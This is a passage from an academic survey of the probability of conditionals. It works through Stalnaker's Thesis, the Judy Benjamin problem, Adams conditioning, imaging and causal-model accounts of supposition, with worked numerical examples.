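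The match with conditional credence doesn't give us a reason to accept Flattening either. Dorr and Mandelkern replace each sequence with an infinitely branching tree, in which every branch is a fresh tree. Flattening can then fail, but the match still holds for every conditional whose antecedent contains no conditionals. The trees may also do better than the sequences with some conditionals whose antecedents do contain conditionals. Suppose John is very likely to go to a party but dislikes Liam, and would probably stay at home if Liam were going. "If Liam will go if John goes, John will go" then sounds improbable. On van Fraassen's sequences it has the same probability as "John will go", but on the trees its probability can be lower.

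Two papers from 2026 show a different limit to Stalnaker's programme. He wanted "if" to apply to propositions, not sentences. Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss (2026), in *Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic*, point out that decision theory needs this too, because it is meant to apply to agents without language. They prove that the logic Stalnaker and Thomason gave in 1970 for conditionals with "every" and "some" is not the logic of any such operation on propositions. In *Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable* (2026), they show that adding axioms can't repair this logic. Arithmetic can be encoded in the true logic of Stalnaker's semantics, so no mechanical list of axioms and rules yields all and only the valid sentences. Neither result affects the logic of sentences like "if I study, I'll pass", which needs no quantifiers and has a complete set of axioms.

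### When the match gives the wrong number

A model can satisfy Stalnaker's Thesis and still give an answer that nobody would give. Bacon imagines ten vases, seven of them fragile, and two of the fragile ones priceless. He asks how confident we should be, after an earthquake, that if vase eight broke if it was dropped, then it is priceless. He says 2/7, or about 0.29, since we seem to learn from the antecedent only that the vase is fragile. Kaufmann calculates that if there was an even chance that the vase was dropped, Bacon's own model gives 0.5 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 2/10, or about 0.24. When the vase was not dropped, the model draws another world to determine whether it breaks, and a vase that is actually sturdy may be fragile in that world.

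Kaufmann's remedy is to keep drawing worlds until we find one where the vase is dropped and is just as fragile as it actually is. In general, we hold fixed whatever affects the outcome and doesn't causally depend on the antecedent. The remedy gives 2/7, but it also changes the probabilities of simple conditionals. If we hold fixed whether the student is diligent, "if I study, I'll pass" has probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, not 0.9.

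Boylan and Mandelkern think that both kinds of answer can be reasonable. In one of their examples, David tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns and then draws a marble. The first urn has ten spotted marbles, eight of them red, and the second has ten unspotted marbles, two of them red. How likely is it that if he picks a red marble, it will be spotted? Eight of the ten red marbles are spotted, which suggests 0.8. But the conditional also seems to be true if and only if he is drawing from the first urn, which suggests 0.5.

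They use a bet to defend the second answer, which might look like a mistake in averaging. Ginger draws a coin from a collection in which some coins have two heads, and may or may not flip it. Suppose you bet that it will land heads if she flips it, and the coin turns out to be double-headed. You could reasonably claim to have won even if she never flips it, whereas de Finetti would call the bet off in that case. If both ways of settling the bet are legitimate, then the English sentence doesn't always express what de Finetti's bet measures, and Stalnaker's Thesis is at best true of one way of using "if".

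### A world for each supposition

Richard Bradley proposed a multidimensional semantics that adds far fewer worlds. In the exam example, each point consists of the actual world, the world that is actual on the supposition that the student studies, and the world that is actual on the supposition that she doesn't. If she studies, the first two are the same. "She passes" is true at a point if she passes in the actual world, and "if she studies, she passes" is true if she passes in the second world.

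The probability of the conditional is then her credence that the second world is one where she passes. This is 0.9 if we set her credences about the second world equal to her credences given that she studies. Stalnaker's Thesis therefore holds for simple conditionals whenever we choose the credences this way, but the structure doesn't require that choice. We could instead set the probability at 0.75 to represent a supposition that holds her diligence fixed. As with the urn, learning about the actual world doesn't by itself restore the match between the conditional's probability and her conditional credence, so she needs a further rule for revising her credences about the other worlds.

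The main advantage of Bradley's semantics is in how it handles "if I study I'll pass, and if I don't I'll fail". Van Fraassen's sequences decide the two halves by independent draws, so they give the sentence probability 0.63, as the theory of Gilio and colleagues does. Treating the halves as independent gives the wrong result when the examiner tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the marks. In Bradley's semantics, the student can put half her credence in points where she passes if she studies and fails if she doesn't, and half in points where the reverse holds. The whole sentence then correctly gets probability 0.5.

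For this she needs credences about combinations of the two supposed worlds, which the exam table doesn't provide. The table is compatible with any value from 0.6 to 0.7 for the whole sentence. She will never observe both worlds, since she can't both study and not study. Bacon adds that Bradley was optimistic about extending the approach to conditionals inside conditionals, but that it was still an open question in 2014 whether this is possible.

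### What two people disagree about

Suppose the friend knows that the student isn't diligent but hasn't told her. She is 90 per cent confident that if she studies, she'll pass, and he is only 50 per cent confident. They seem to disagree, but if each conditional is indexed to the speaker's evidence, they are talking about different propositions. Worse, his credence in *her* proposition is 0.82, so he ought to tell her that what she said is probably true while refusing to say it himself.

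Another worry is that a hearer may not know what the speaker's evidence is, and then it seems that he can't know what she has said. Bacon has a good answer. The index is a rule that gives the speaker's evidence in each world, something like "whatever she knows now", rather than a particular body of evidence. Suppose Alice will hear about a coin only if someone flips it and it lands tails. Bob doesn't know whether she has heard anything, but he can still work out that "if it was flipped, it landed heads" is true as said by Alice exactly when she has heard nothing. If the chance of a flip was 0.1, his credence in what she would be saying is 0.95, although his own conditional credence in heads given a flip is 0.5.

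So Bob can understand Alice, but we still don't know what the student and her friend disagree about. Bacon points out that when someone asserts a conditional, the listener's evidence usually comes to match the speaker's in the relevant respects. If the friend explains why he is doubtful, the student's credence also falls to 0.5, and they both then use a conditional indexed to the new evidence. This describes how the disagreement might end, but they seemed to disagree before he explained anything.

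A better reply is that people in a conversation often use a single index. It might be what they both know, which here is what the student knows, or everything they know between them, which is what the friend knows. If the student is aware that her friend knows which sort of person she is, their credences are as follows.

| | Student | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional indexed to what both know | 0.90 | 0.82 |
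| Conditional indexed to all they know between them | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Pass, given study | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The student's 0.75 is an average because she doesn't know whether she is diligent. The second conditional is certain to be true if she is and has an even chance of being true if she isn't.

With either index, they now disagree about one proposition, which she finds more probable than he does. But neither row contains both 0.90 and 0.50, the numbers they would give if asked how likely she is to pass if she studies. The obvious description of that difference is that they have different conditional credences and would pay different prices for the same called-off bet. A defender of the suppositional view can say this without appealing to conditional propositions.

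The objection has less force when the student is deliberating alone, because only her own evidence matters. Bacon suggests that a conditional indexed to one's evidence could have a special role in one's thinking, whatever "if" means in English. But her evidence changes while she deliberates. If she concludes on Friday that she will probably pass if she studies, and reconsiders on Saturday after the friend has spoken, she is assessing a different proposition, although she would naturally say that she had changed her mind about the same one.

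## Learning from someone else what an act would lead to

The friend changed the student's conditional credence by telling her an ordinary fact, that she isn't diligent. But advisers often give us only a conditional. Suppose a driver is choosing between two roads, and someone who knows the area says, "If you take the left road, you'll probably be late." If this sentence expresses no proposition, as Adams and Edgington think, the driver can't conditionalize on it. Jeffrey conditioning doesn't help either, because it starts from new credences in propositions, and she has only a new conditional credence.

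She could conditionalize on the fact that he said it. But then she needs credences about what he would have said if the roads had been different, and she may never have thought about that. So philosophers have looked for rules that take the new conditional credence as given and determine what else should change.

### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen published the standard test case in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each territory has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four quarters a credence of 1/4. Headquarters then radios her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. According to Douven and Romeijn (2009), her credences in the two company areas given that she is in Red territory should now be 3/4 and 1/4. Headquarters hasn't told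 her whether she is in Red territory, so it seems her credence in Blue should stay at 1/2.

One popular rule gives a different answer. Under this rule, she should adopt whichever credences satisfy the new constraint and are closest to her old ones, as measured by relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence). To calculate this, we multiply the new credence in each cell by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and add up the results. *Updating Probabilities* describes the rule as a generalization of Jeffrey conditioning, which counts in its favor.

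Let r be Judy's new credence in Red. The relative entropy is then

r ln(r/0.5) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.5) + rK,

where K = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.131.

The terms before rK measure how far she shifts her credence between Red and Blue, and they are smallest when r is 0.5. K measures the change she must make within Red because of the message. Since K is multiplied by r, she can reduce the total by making r a little smaller than 0.5. The total is smallest when ln(r/(1 − r)) = −K, which makes r about 0.467 and raises her credence in Blue to about 0.533.

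K is above zero unless the message matches what she already thought. She would therefore also become more confident of Blue if headquarters had given odds of 3 to 1 against the Headquarters Company area, or any other odds except even. If she knows that such a message is coming, she can predict that her credence in Blue will rise or stay the same. Someone who plans to conditionalize can't expect this, because her present credence is the average of the credences she might end up with. The effect is larger if headquarters is certain that she is in the Headquarters Company area if she is in Red. Her credence in Red then falls to 1/3, as it would if she conditionalized on the material conditional, which eliminates one of the four quarters.

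### Adams conditioning

Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that a change in conditional belief can be basic, meaning that it needn't come from conditionalizing on some fact. He proposed a rule for such changes called Adams conditioning. In the form that McNamara (2024) gives, an agent who changes her credence in C given A should have this new credence in any X:

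new P(X) = P(A and C and X) × new P(C|A)/old P(C|A) + P(A and not C and X) × new P(not C|A)/old P(not C|A) + P(not A and X).

Judy multiplies one half of Red by 0.75/0.5 and the other by 0.25/0.5, and leaves Blue alone.

| | Before | Relative entropy | Adams conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters Company | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Blue | 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.500 |

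Adams conditioning changes the credence conditional on something while keeping the credence in the condition itself fixed. Jeffrey conditioning does the reverse, as when the student found her notes and her credence in studying changed but her credences conditional on studying stayed the same. *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley 2012) derives both rules, and ordinary conditionalization, from the same two principles.

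We can also get Judy's 0.5 by measuring distance in the opposite direction, with the old and new credences swapped in the formula. The change within Red then counts in proportion to her *old* credence in Red, which is fixed, so moving towards Blue doesn't reduce the distance. Since changing one's credences as little as possible gives 0.533 or 0.5 depending on which way we measure, it's hard to believe that this idea could settle the question.

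Benjamin Eva, Stephan Hartmann and Soroush Rafiee Rad defend an account based on distances of this kind. When someone learns that C is certain if A, they recommend conditionalizing on the material conditional, along with anything else she learns at the same time. For other conditionals, they recommend minimizing a distance. Günther and Trpin say that Eva and his coauthors add a separate constraint on the credence in A because they recognize that it should often change. Günther and Trpin object that this strategy fails when propositions other than A and C matter. A more basic worry is that we wanted to get the constraint on A from the rule itself.

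### When the condition is one's own act

Suppose the driver's credences have the same structure as Judy's. She has credence 0.5 that she will take the left road, and she thinks that if she does, she is equally likely to be late or on time. The adviser's warning raises her credence in being late, given that she takes the left road, to 0.75. On the relative entropy rule, her credence that she will take the left road falls to 0.467.

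The rule gives the same 0.467 if he tells her instead that she will probably be on time, so the bad news about the left road doesn't justify the drop. The rule makes her less confident that she will perform an act merely because she has learned something about its result. This doesn't affect the comparison between the roads, because her conditional credence is 0.75 on any of these rules, but it does affect her other beliefs, including her credence that she will be late at all.

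Adams conditioning keeps her act credence at 0.5, which is better but can still be wrong. Suppose she wants to be on time, and her credence in being on time if she takes the right road is 0.5. Before she spoke to the adviser, she had no reason to prefer either road. If the adviser tells her that she has a 0.75 chance of being on time on the left road, she has a good reason to take it. If she thinks she usually acts on good reasons, she should become more confident that she will. If another driver has the same credences and hears the same advice, but wants to be late to miss the speeches at a wedding, he should become less confident that he will take the left road. No rule that uses only credences can give the right result for both drivers, because they differ only in what they want.

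A defender of Adams conditioning can say that two things happen here. The driver learns about the road, and then she makes up her mind. Adams conditioning describes the learning, and when her act credence rises to, say, 0.9, she can use Jeffrey conditioning:

| | Before | After the advice | After deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, on time | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| Left, late | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
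| Right | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

This seems the right way to describe the simple case. It also fits the view of Levi and Spohn that a deliberating agent has no act credence. On their view, the driver raises her credence in being on time, given that she goes left, from 0.5 to 0.75, and has nothing else in the table to update. She can't use the relative entropy rule, because it needs the act credence to calculate the distance.

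But advice can also be evidence about what the agent will do, apart from giving her a reason to do it. In the earlier example, a diligent student has a 0.8 chance of studying, and only a diligent student is certain to pass if she studies. Suppose the candid friend says, "If you study, you're certain to pass." The student can infer that she is diligent, and her credence that she will study should rise from 0.5 to 0.8 before she has decided anything. Adams conditioning would leave it at 0.5. Bradley allows for this, because he thinks a change in conditional belief can give someone grounds for changing other beliefs, and that we should treat rules of conditioning as tools for judgment rather than as valid rules of inference.

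### Causes and symptoms

Some conditionals are about the causes of A, not its effects. Vandenburgh (2020), in *Conditional learning through causal models*, gives a medical example. Your credence that you have a disease is 0.1. The test for it always detects the disease but also gives false positives, and your credence in a positive result is 0.2. Then you learn that if the test is positive, you have the disease. You seem to have learned only that there are no false positives, so your credence in a positive result should fall to 0.1 and your credence in the disease shouldn't change. Adams conditioning instead keeps your credence in a positive result at 0.2, so learning that the test is more accurate raises your credence in the disease from 0.1 to 0.2.

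Conditionalizing on the material conditional is closer but not quite right. It removes your 0.1 credence in a false positive and scales up the rest, so the disease and the positive result each get a credence of 1/9, or about 0.11.

Vandenburgh's solution is to include causal structure in the agent's beliefs. A causal model has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its causes and from independent background factors. Here the test is positive if you have the disease or if some other factor triggers it, and the other factor has probability 1/9. Learning a conditional involves two steps:

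1. If the current model does not connect A and C in the right way, the agent adopts one that does.
2. She rules out background factors that would make the conditional false, and conditionalizes on what remains. She also rules out cases where the conditional holds only because C is true anyway.

In the medical example, the model already has the right structure. You rule out the other factor, and your credences in the disease and the positive result are then both 0.1. Without the last part of step 2, you would keep the cases where you have the disease and the other factor is also present, and your credence in the disease would be 1/9 again.

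To illustrate the first step, suppose you give rain and a party credence 0.5 each and think they are independent. When you learn that the party will be cancelled if it rains, you adopt a model where rain prevents the party. Your credence in rain stays at 0.5, and your credence in the party falls to 0.25. In general, Vandenburgh thinks that when you learn "If A, then C", your credence in A stays the same if A causes C and falls if C causes A. In a conditional about what an act would lead to, A causes C, so his account agrees with Adams conditioning about the road. But if a passenger says, "If you take the left road, you've misread the map," the driver should probably become less confident that she will go left. Adams conditioning would instead make her more confident that she has misread the map.

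The credence in A can also rise. McNamara mentions an example of this from Douven and Romeijn, and Vandenburgh gives a version with numbers. You see Sue buying a ski outfit, then hear that if she passed her exam, her father will take her on a ski holiday. This makes it more likely that she passed. Suppose you had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she had passed and another 10 per cent chance that she would go skiing without having passed. If you are now sure that she is going, your credence that she passed should be 50 per cent. To get this result, you have to learn the conditional first and then reconsider what you saw in the shop. If you were already certain of the ski trip, you would learn nothing new from the conditional.

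Two gaps in the account matter for the driver. Vandenburgh assumes that a listener can work out the new causal model from the conditional and its context, but gives no general procedure for doing so. He also leaves "probably" conditionals, like the adviser's, for future work. For example, if you hear that a positive test makes the disease 95 per cent likely, you can't tell from the conditional whether false positives are rarer than you thought or the disease is more common.

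### Jeffrey imaging

Günther (2018), in *Learning, Conditionals, Causation*, returns to the idea that a conditional expresses a proposition. He uses Stalnaker's account, on which "if A, C" is true if C is true in the most similar world where A is true. The agent learns this proposition by imaging, which moves probability from each world where the proposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. When she is less than certain of the conditional, only part of the probability moves, which Günther calls Jeffrey imaging.

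We can divide the worlds where the driver goes right by what would have happened on the left road. Suppose that for each world where "if I go left, I'll be late" is false, the most similar world where it is true is one where she takes the same road. To raise her credence in the conditional from 0.5 to 0.75, we have to move half of the probability of each world where it is false to the most similar world where it is true.

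| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left, late | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Left, on time | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Right, would have been late on the left | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Right, would have been on time on the left | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Her act credence stays at 0.5, and the left road gets the same numbers as under Adams conditioning. She also learns something about the worlds where she goes right, which makes sense because the left road is equally slow whether or not she takes it.

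These numbers depend on which worlds count as similar. If the closest world to "left, on time" were one where she goes right, learning the conditional with certainty would reduce her act credence to 0.25. Günther says his method gives the correct answers to the Judy Benjamin problem and to a set of test cases by Douven. Vandenburgh replies that it can do this only if similarity between worlds follows the causal structure, so it is the causal structure that explains the correct answers. I find no obvious answer to this objection in Günther's method, which includes no account of what makes worlds similar.

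Eva and Hartmann, in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, raise a different problem. In their formulation of Jeffrey imaging, the agent images on a proposition and on its negation, then averages the two results using her new credences as weights. One of their cases has four worlds, which we can treat as four roads. The driver's credences are 0.30 for the coast road, 0.08 for the valley road, 0.22 for the forest road and 0.40 for the motorway, and the valley road and the motorway are the most similar to the coast road. Suppose she raises her credence in the coast road to 0.35. Imaging on its negation moves most of the coast road's probability to the motorway. As a result, her credence that she will avoid the motorway falls from 0.60 to about 0.58, even though taking the coast road is a way of avoiding it. Eva and Hartmann are discussing supposing that an act is more likely, not learning a conditional,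 so their case doesn't directly refute Günther. But the result is strange for any rule meant to describe becoming more confident of something.

### Why the adviser said it

At the start we set aside the simplest option, conditionalizing on the fact that the adviser spoke. *Probability Update* (Grove 2013), which Grove and Joseph Halpern first published in 1997, argues that this works for Judy Benjamin. The method requires a larger set of possibilities that includes what headquarters might say. *Updating Probabilities* reports that when Judy conditionalizes on getting the message, her credence in each of the two Blue quarters stays at 1/4. We should expect this if headquarters is equally likely to send that message whether she is in Red or Blue. If she thinks headquarters would send it mainly to soldiers in Blue, her credence in Blue should rise.

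The same method can include how much the driver trusts the adviser. Collins, Krzyżanowska and colleagues, in *Conditionals and testimony*, model a source who is either reliable, and asserts a conditional exactly when it holds, or unreliable, and asserts it at random. Suppose the driver has credence 1/3 that there are roadworks on the left road. If there are, she is certain to be late if she goes left, and otherwise she has a 1/4 chance of being late. Her conditional credence is therefore 0.5. The adviser has a 0.6 chance of being reliable, and if he isn't, he has an even chance of saying "if you go left, you'll be late" whatever the facts are. So he says it with probability 0.8 if there are roadworks and 0.2 if there aren't. After hearing him, she has credence 2/3 in roadworks, and her conditional credence is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75. With a 0.9 chance that he is reliable, it would be about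 0.93. Her act credence stays the same either way, because roadworks and the adviser's reliability are independent of which road she takes.

Collins and colleagues also ran ten experiments on how people respond to conditionals. In some, participants read that they were at a car dealership, and that nobody, one person or four people told them, "If a car on this lot is a Mercedes, then it's black." In others, the speaker was a medical student or a professor of medicine. Different participants saw different versions, and most rated probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. Being told the conditional reliably raised the conditional probability. In the second experiment, one speaker raised it compared with none (t = 6.09, p < 0.001), but four speakers had no larger effect than one. Professors had a larger effect than students (t = 3.72, p = 0.005). Participants' ratings of the antecedent and the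 consequent didn't reliably change.

They did change when the antecedent or consequent seemed unlikely beforehand. People who heard "if Lisa is majoring in astrophysics, she's working late in the library" became more confident that Lisa, a student at a liberal arts college, was majoring in astrophysics.

| | Unlikely beforehand | Middling | Likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | Rises | No reliable change | Falls if four people say it; no reliable change with an expert |
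| Consequent | Rises | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Adams conditioning fits the results for the antecedent in the middle column, but not the rise in the left column. Minimizing relative entropy does worse, since it always lowers credence in the antecedent when the conditional credence goes up. Collins and colleagues tried five versions of their own model, and none fits all the results. The simplest can't change credence in the antecedent. Another can, but it always raises credence in the consequent.

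These results describe what people do, which may not be what they should do, though the rise for unlikely antecedents seems reasonable. We usually mention a possibility only if we think it is worth considering, so hearing about astrophysics is some evidence that Lisa studies it. But the participants were judging cars, patients and other students, not their own choices. If the adviser mentions a left road that the driver had ruled out, she may become more likely to take it because she now knows it's open. If he mentions it only to warn her that she would be late, however, she learns of both a new option and a reason against it, and her act credence may hardly change.

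## Supposing that an act were performed

The driver wants to know what would happen if they took the left road, which calls for subjunctive supposition. If studying has no effect on the exam, the student's credence in passing under subjunctive supposition is 0.60, not the 0.9 that the ratio formula gives. Getting 0.60 requires a different calculation, and philosophers have proposed several.

Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, ask why we need subjunctive supposition, since it often means imagining things that we know didn't happen, such as the war that would have followed if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. They answer that we use it to make decisions and to test explanations. After an explosion, for example, we may want to know whether chemical X could have caused it. We then have to ask whether there would have been an explosion if X had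 been present. We learn nothing by supposing that X was in fact present, since we know that there was an explosion and would go on believing it.

### Moving probability to the closest world

Lewis introduced imaging in the same 1976 paper as his triviality proof. Unlike conditional credences, imaging requires every world to have a closest world where the supposition is true. Eva and colleagues put two conditions on closeness. If A is true at a world, the closest A-world is that world itself. And if B is true at the closest A-world, and A is true at the closest B-world, then the closest A-world and the closest B-world are the same.

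To image on "she studies", we take three steps:

1. Each world where the student studies keeps its probability.
2. Each world where she doesn't study gives all its probability to the closest world where she does.
3. We add up the probabilities of the worlds where she passes.

Suppose that studying has no effect on whether she passes. If she passes without studying, then she also passes in the closest world where she studies. The same holds for failing.

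| World | Before | Gives its probability to | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | itself | 0.60 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | itself | 0.40 |
| Not study and pass | 0.15 | study and pass | 0 |
| Not study and fail | 0.35 | study and fail | 0 |

On this supposition, her credence in passing is 0.60, whereas conditionalization gives 0.9. Lewis thought that imaging and conditionalization each make a minimal change, but in different senses. Imaging moves probability no further than necessary to another world, and conditionalization preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the worlds that remain.

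Eva and colleagues find the same contrast in theories of all-or-nothing belief. Computer scientists say that someone revises her beliefs when she learns more about a world that hasn't changed, and updates them when she learns that the world has changed. To compare these theories with the numerical ones, Eva and colleagues assume that someone believes whatever she gives a high enough credence. They find conditions under which conditionalization fits with revision, and others under which imaging fits with updating. There don't seem to be any such conditions for conditionalization and updating, or for imaging and revision.

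Imaging also gives an answer for a student who is certain that she won't study, for whom the ratio formula gives 0/0. If her credence in passing is 0.3 and she thinks studying has no effect, she moves 0.3 to "study and pass" and 0.7 to "study and fail". Her model only has to include worlds where she studies, even though she gives them no credence. But the result depends on which worlds we choose as closest, so we have to justify that choice.

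### When a proposition does the work

In the table, Stalnaker's conditional "if she were to study, she would pass" is true at two worlds, "study and pass" and "not study and pass", because she passes in the closest study-world to each. Their probabilities add up to 0.60, the same as with imaging.

Lewis proved that this always happens when each world has a single closest A-world. After imaging on A, the probability of C is the total original probability of the worlds whose closest A-world is a C-world, and those are the worlds where Stalnaker's conditional is true. So the student's credence in passing, on the supposition that she were to study, is her credence in an ordinary proposition, even though her conditional credence of 0.9 can't be identified with her credence in any proposition.

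The two values still match after the friend learns the result. If he hears that the student passed, only the two worlds where she passes remain, so his credence in the conditional becomes 1. If he images his new credences on her studying, he also gets 1. If he hears that she failed, both values are 0. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, the values average to 0.60, as they should.

The result depends on no two worlds being tied for closest. Suppose the student thinks that studying might or might not have helped in the world where she fails without studying, and that the worlds where she studies and passes and where she studies and fails are equally close to it. Peter Gärdenfors generalized imaging in 1982 to let a world divide its probability among several closest worlds. If the two study-worlds get equal shares of that world's 0.35, her credence in passing, on the supposition that she studies, is 0.45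 + 0.15 + 0.175 = 0.775.

In that case, Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, count the conditional as true only if the student passes in all the closest worlds, so its probability is still 0.60. "If she were to study, she would fail" is true only where she studies and fails, and has probability 0.05. The two probabilities add up to 0.65, because neither conditional is true in the remaining 0.35. Such values form what statisticians call a belief function rather than a probability function, because an "or" sentence can have a higher value than the total for its mutually exclusive parts.

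Flaminio and colleagues prove that the probabilities of such conditionals always match the updated credences if and only if no worlds tie for closest. If there are ties, a conditional can be less probable than its consequent is after the update, but never more probable.

Conditionalizing on an antecedent can give the consequent a different probability from that of the conditional. We can represent conditionalizing on the student's studying as general imaging in which each world where she doesn't study gives nine-tenths of its probability to "study and pass" and one-tenth to "study and fail". This puts her credence in passing at 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.90. But both worlds where she doesn't study have ties for the closest world where she does, so the conditional is true only where she studies and passes, and has probability 0.45. Stalnaker's Thesis fails partly because conditionalization divides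 a world's probability, whereas a proposition has to be either true or false at that world.

The theorem holds for a given finite set of worlds, so we could respond to a tie by adding worlds. If we split the 0.35 into a world where studying would have helped and one where it wouldn't, each world again has a single closest study-world, and the conditional has probability 0.775. This response assumes conditional excluded middle, the principle that either she would have passed if she had studied, or she would not have passed if she had studied. Lewis rejected the principle and Stalnaker accepted it. Someone who accepts it has to say what makes one of these conditionals true rather than the other, which was also a problem for van Fraassen's sequences.

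### Causal models

How close two worlds seem overall isn't a good guide to which world should receive the probability. If diligent students are much more likely than others to study, a world where an idle student studies may seem stranger than one where a diligent student does. But if we assigned probability on that basis, a student who supposed that she were to study would also have to suppose that she was diligent, even if she is idle.

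Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, avoid this by starting with a causal model. In their example, Alice works in an office with a fire alarm. A fire makes the building hot and sets off the alarm, which alerts her colleague Bob and leads people to evacuate. Alice thinks that there is a 0.005 chance of a fire, and that the alarm goes off with probability 0.98 if there is one and 0.15 if there isn't.

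If Alice learns that the alarm has gone off, she conditionalizes and becomes more confident that there is a fire. If she supposes that the alarm were to go off, she deletes the causal arrow from fire to alarm, sets the alarm to "on", and recalculates. These changes represent an intervention, such as a malfunction. Gebharter and colleagues also consider partial supposition, in which she raises her credence that the alarm is on to 0.8 instead of 1.

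| Credence that | Now | Indicative | Indicative, partial | Subjunctive | Subjunctive, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm goes off | 0.154 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| There is a fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| The building is hot | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Bob hears the alarm | 0.155 | 0.95 | 0.762 | 0.95 | 0.762 |
| People evacuate | 0.160 | 0.98 | 0.786 | 0.98 | 0.786 |

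Mood makes no difference to Alice's credences about the effects of the alarm. It matters only for the fire and the heat, which don't depend on the alarm. The partial indicative column follows Jeffrey conditioning. There was no generally accepted rule for the partial subjunctive column, and Gebharter and colleagues propose theirs as a new one. (Eva and colleagues also distinguish four types of supposition, but they divide each mood into all-or-nothing judgments and numerical ones.)

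The same method works for the student with the candid friend. When she supposes an intervention that makes her study, her credence that she is diligent doesn't change. Her credence in passing is therefore 0.75, the number we got earlier by holding her diligence fixed, not 0.9.

Gebharter and colleagues show that an intervention is a case of general imaging. The model with the deleted arrow determines how each world's probability is divided among the worlds where the alarm goes off. They also point out that general imaging can turn any probability distribution into any other. Without causal constraints, supposing an effect can change one's credence in its cause. This supports Vandenburgh's point about Jeffrey imaging, that similarity between worlds has to follow the causal structure.

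However, their version of imaging breaks the condition that an A-world is its own closest A-world. Take a world where the alarm goes off and Bob hears it. Five per cent of this world's probability still goes to worlds where he doesn't hear it. The totals are right for someone wondering what an alarm would lead to. But we can't use the rule to work out what would have happened in each world, and the theorem of Flaminio and colleagues implies that its results can't in general be the probabilities of a conditional of the kind they study. Gebharter and colleagues say that they aren't trying to model similarity between worlds.

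### Two coins from one factory

Another approach, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed around 1980, uses chances, or objective probabilities. Elstein and Williams motivate it like this. If Sian knows that the chance of B given A is 0.8, then her credence in B, on the supposition that A were true, should be 0.8. If she doesn't know the chance, she should use her expectation of it. Writing ch(C|A) for a conditional chance, we get

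credence in C on the subjunctive supposition of A = the sum, over each possible value x, of x × P(ch(C|A) = x).

They argue for using the expectation. Suppose we measure the accuracy of these credences by their distance from the true conditional chances. Then, by a theorem of de Finetti's, someone whose credences aren't expectations of the chances could have had other credences that were more accurate whatever the chances turned out to be.

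Skyrms's rule can give a very different number from conditional credence. Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* gives an example with two coins, A and B, from the same factory. Either both have a 0.9 chance of landing heads or both have a 0.9 chance of landing tails, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. Given the bias, the flips are independent. You are holding coin A, and nature is about to flip coin B.

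Suppose first that you expect to flip coin A. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the factory's coins favour heads, so coin B is likely to land heads too. Your conditional credence is

P(B heads|A heads) = (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.41/0.50 = 0.82.

But you could also place coin A on the table with heads showing, which wouldn't affect coin B. Whichever way the coins are biased, the chance that B lands heads given that A shows heads is the same as the chance that B lands heads. So the expected conditional chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

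| Bias of both coins | Credence now | Credence after A lands heads | Chance of B heads given A heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards heads | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Towards tails | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the chances, using these credences | 0.50 | 0.82 | |

Both numbers are averages of the two chances in the last column. The average is 0.5 when weighted by your present credences about the bias, and 0.82 when weighted by the credences you would have after learning that A landed heads. Fusco describes the first as the expectation of a ratio and the second as a ratio of expectations. They can differ only if A's landing heads is evidence about the chances. In ordinary cases they are often equal. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, introduces Stalnaker's Thesis by asking how confident you are that a card from a standard deck is a diamond if it's red. Half the red cards are diamonds,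 so the answer is 1/2. Skyrms's rule also gives 1/2 if you are certain that each card had an equal chance of being drawn.

In the coin case, we can also identify the proposition that has probability 0.5. It is "if I were to place coin A heads up, coin B would land heads". Since placing A can't affect B, this proposition is true in exactly the worlds where B lands heads.

### After the coin has landed

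Suppose you place coin A tails up, and coin B then lands heads. You should be certain that if you had placed A heads up, B would still have landed heads. But Skyrms's rule, as we have stated it, uses the chances from before the flip. Your credence that the coins favour heads has risen to 0.9, so your expectation of the earlier chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is too low.

Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, discusses the best-known example of this problem, from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on a fair coin, which then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems to be certainly true, although the chance was 0.5. (The coin is indeterministic, so its landing heads doesn't reveal some hidden condition that made it land that way.)

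Edgington has a good reply to anyone who insists that people are mistaken about the bet and that the probability really is 0.5. In her example, someone rubs a rabbit's foot, wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets, and says that if he hadn't rubbed it, he would have lost. If we always go by the earlier chances, this piece of magical thinking is very probably true.

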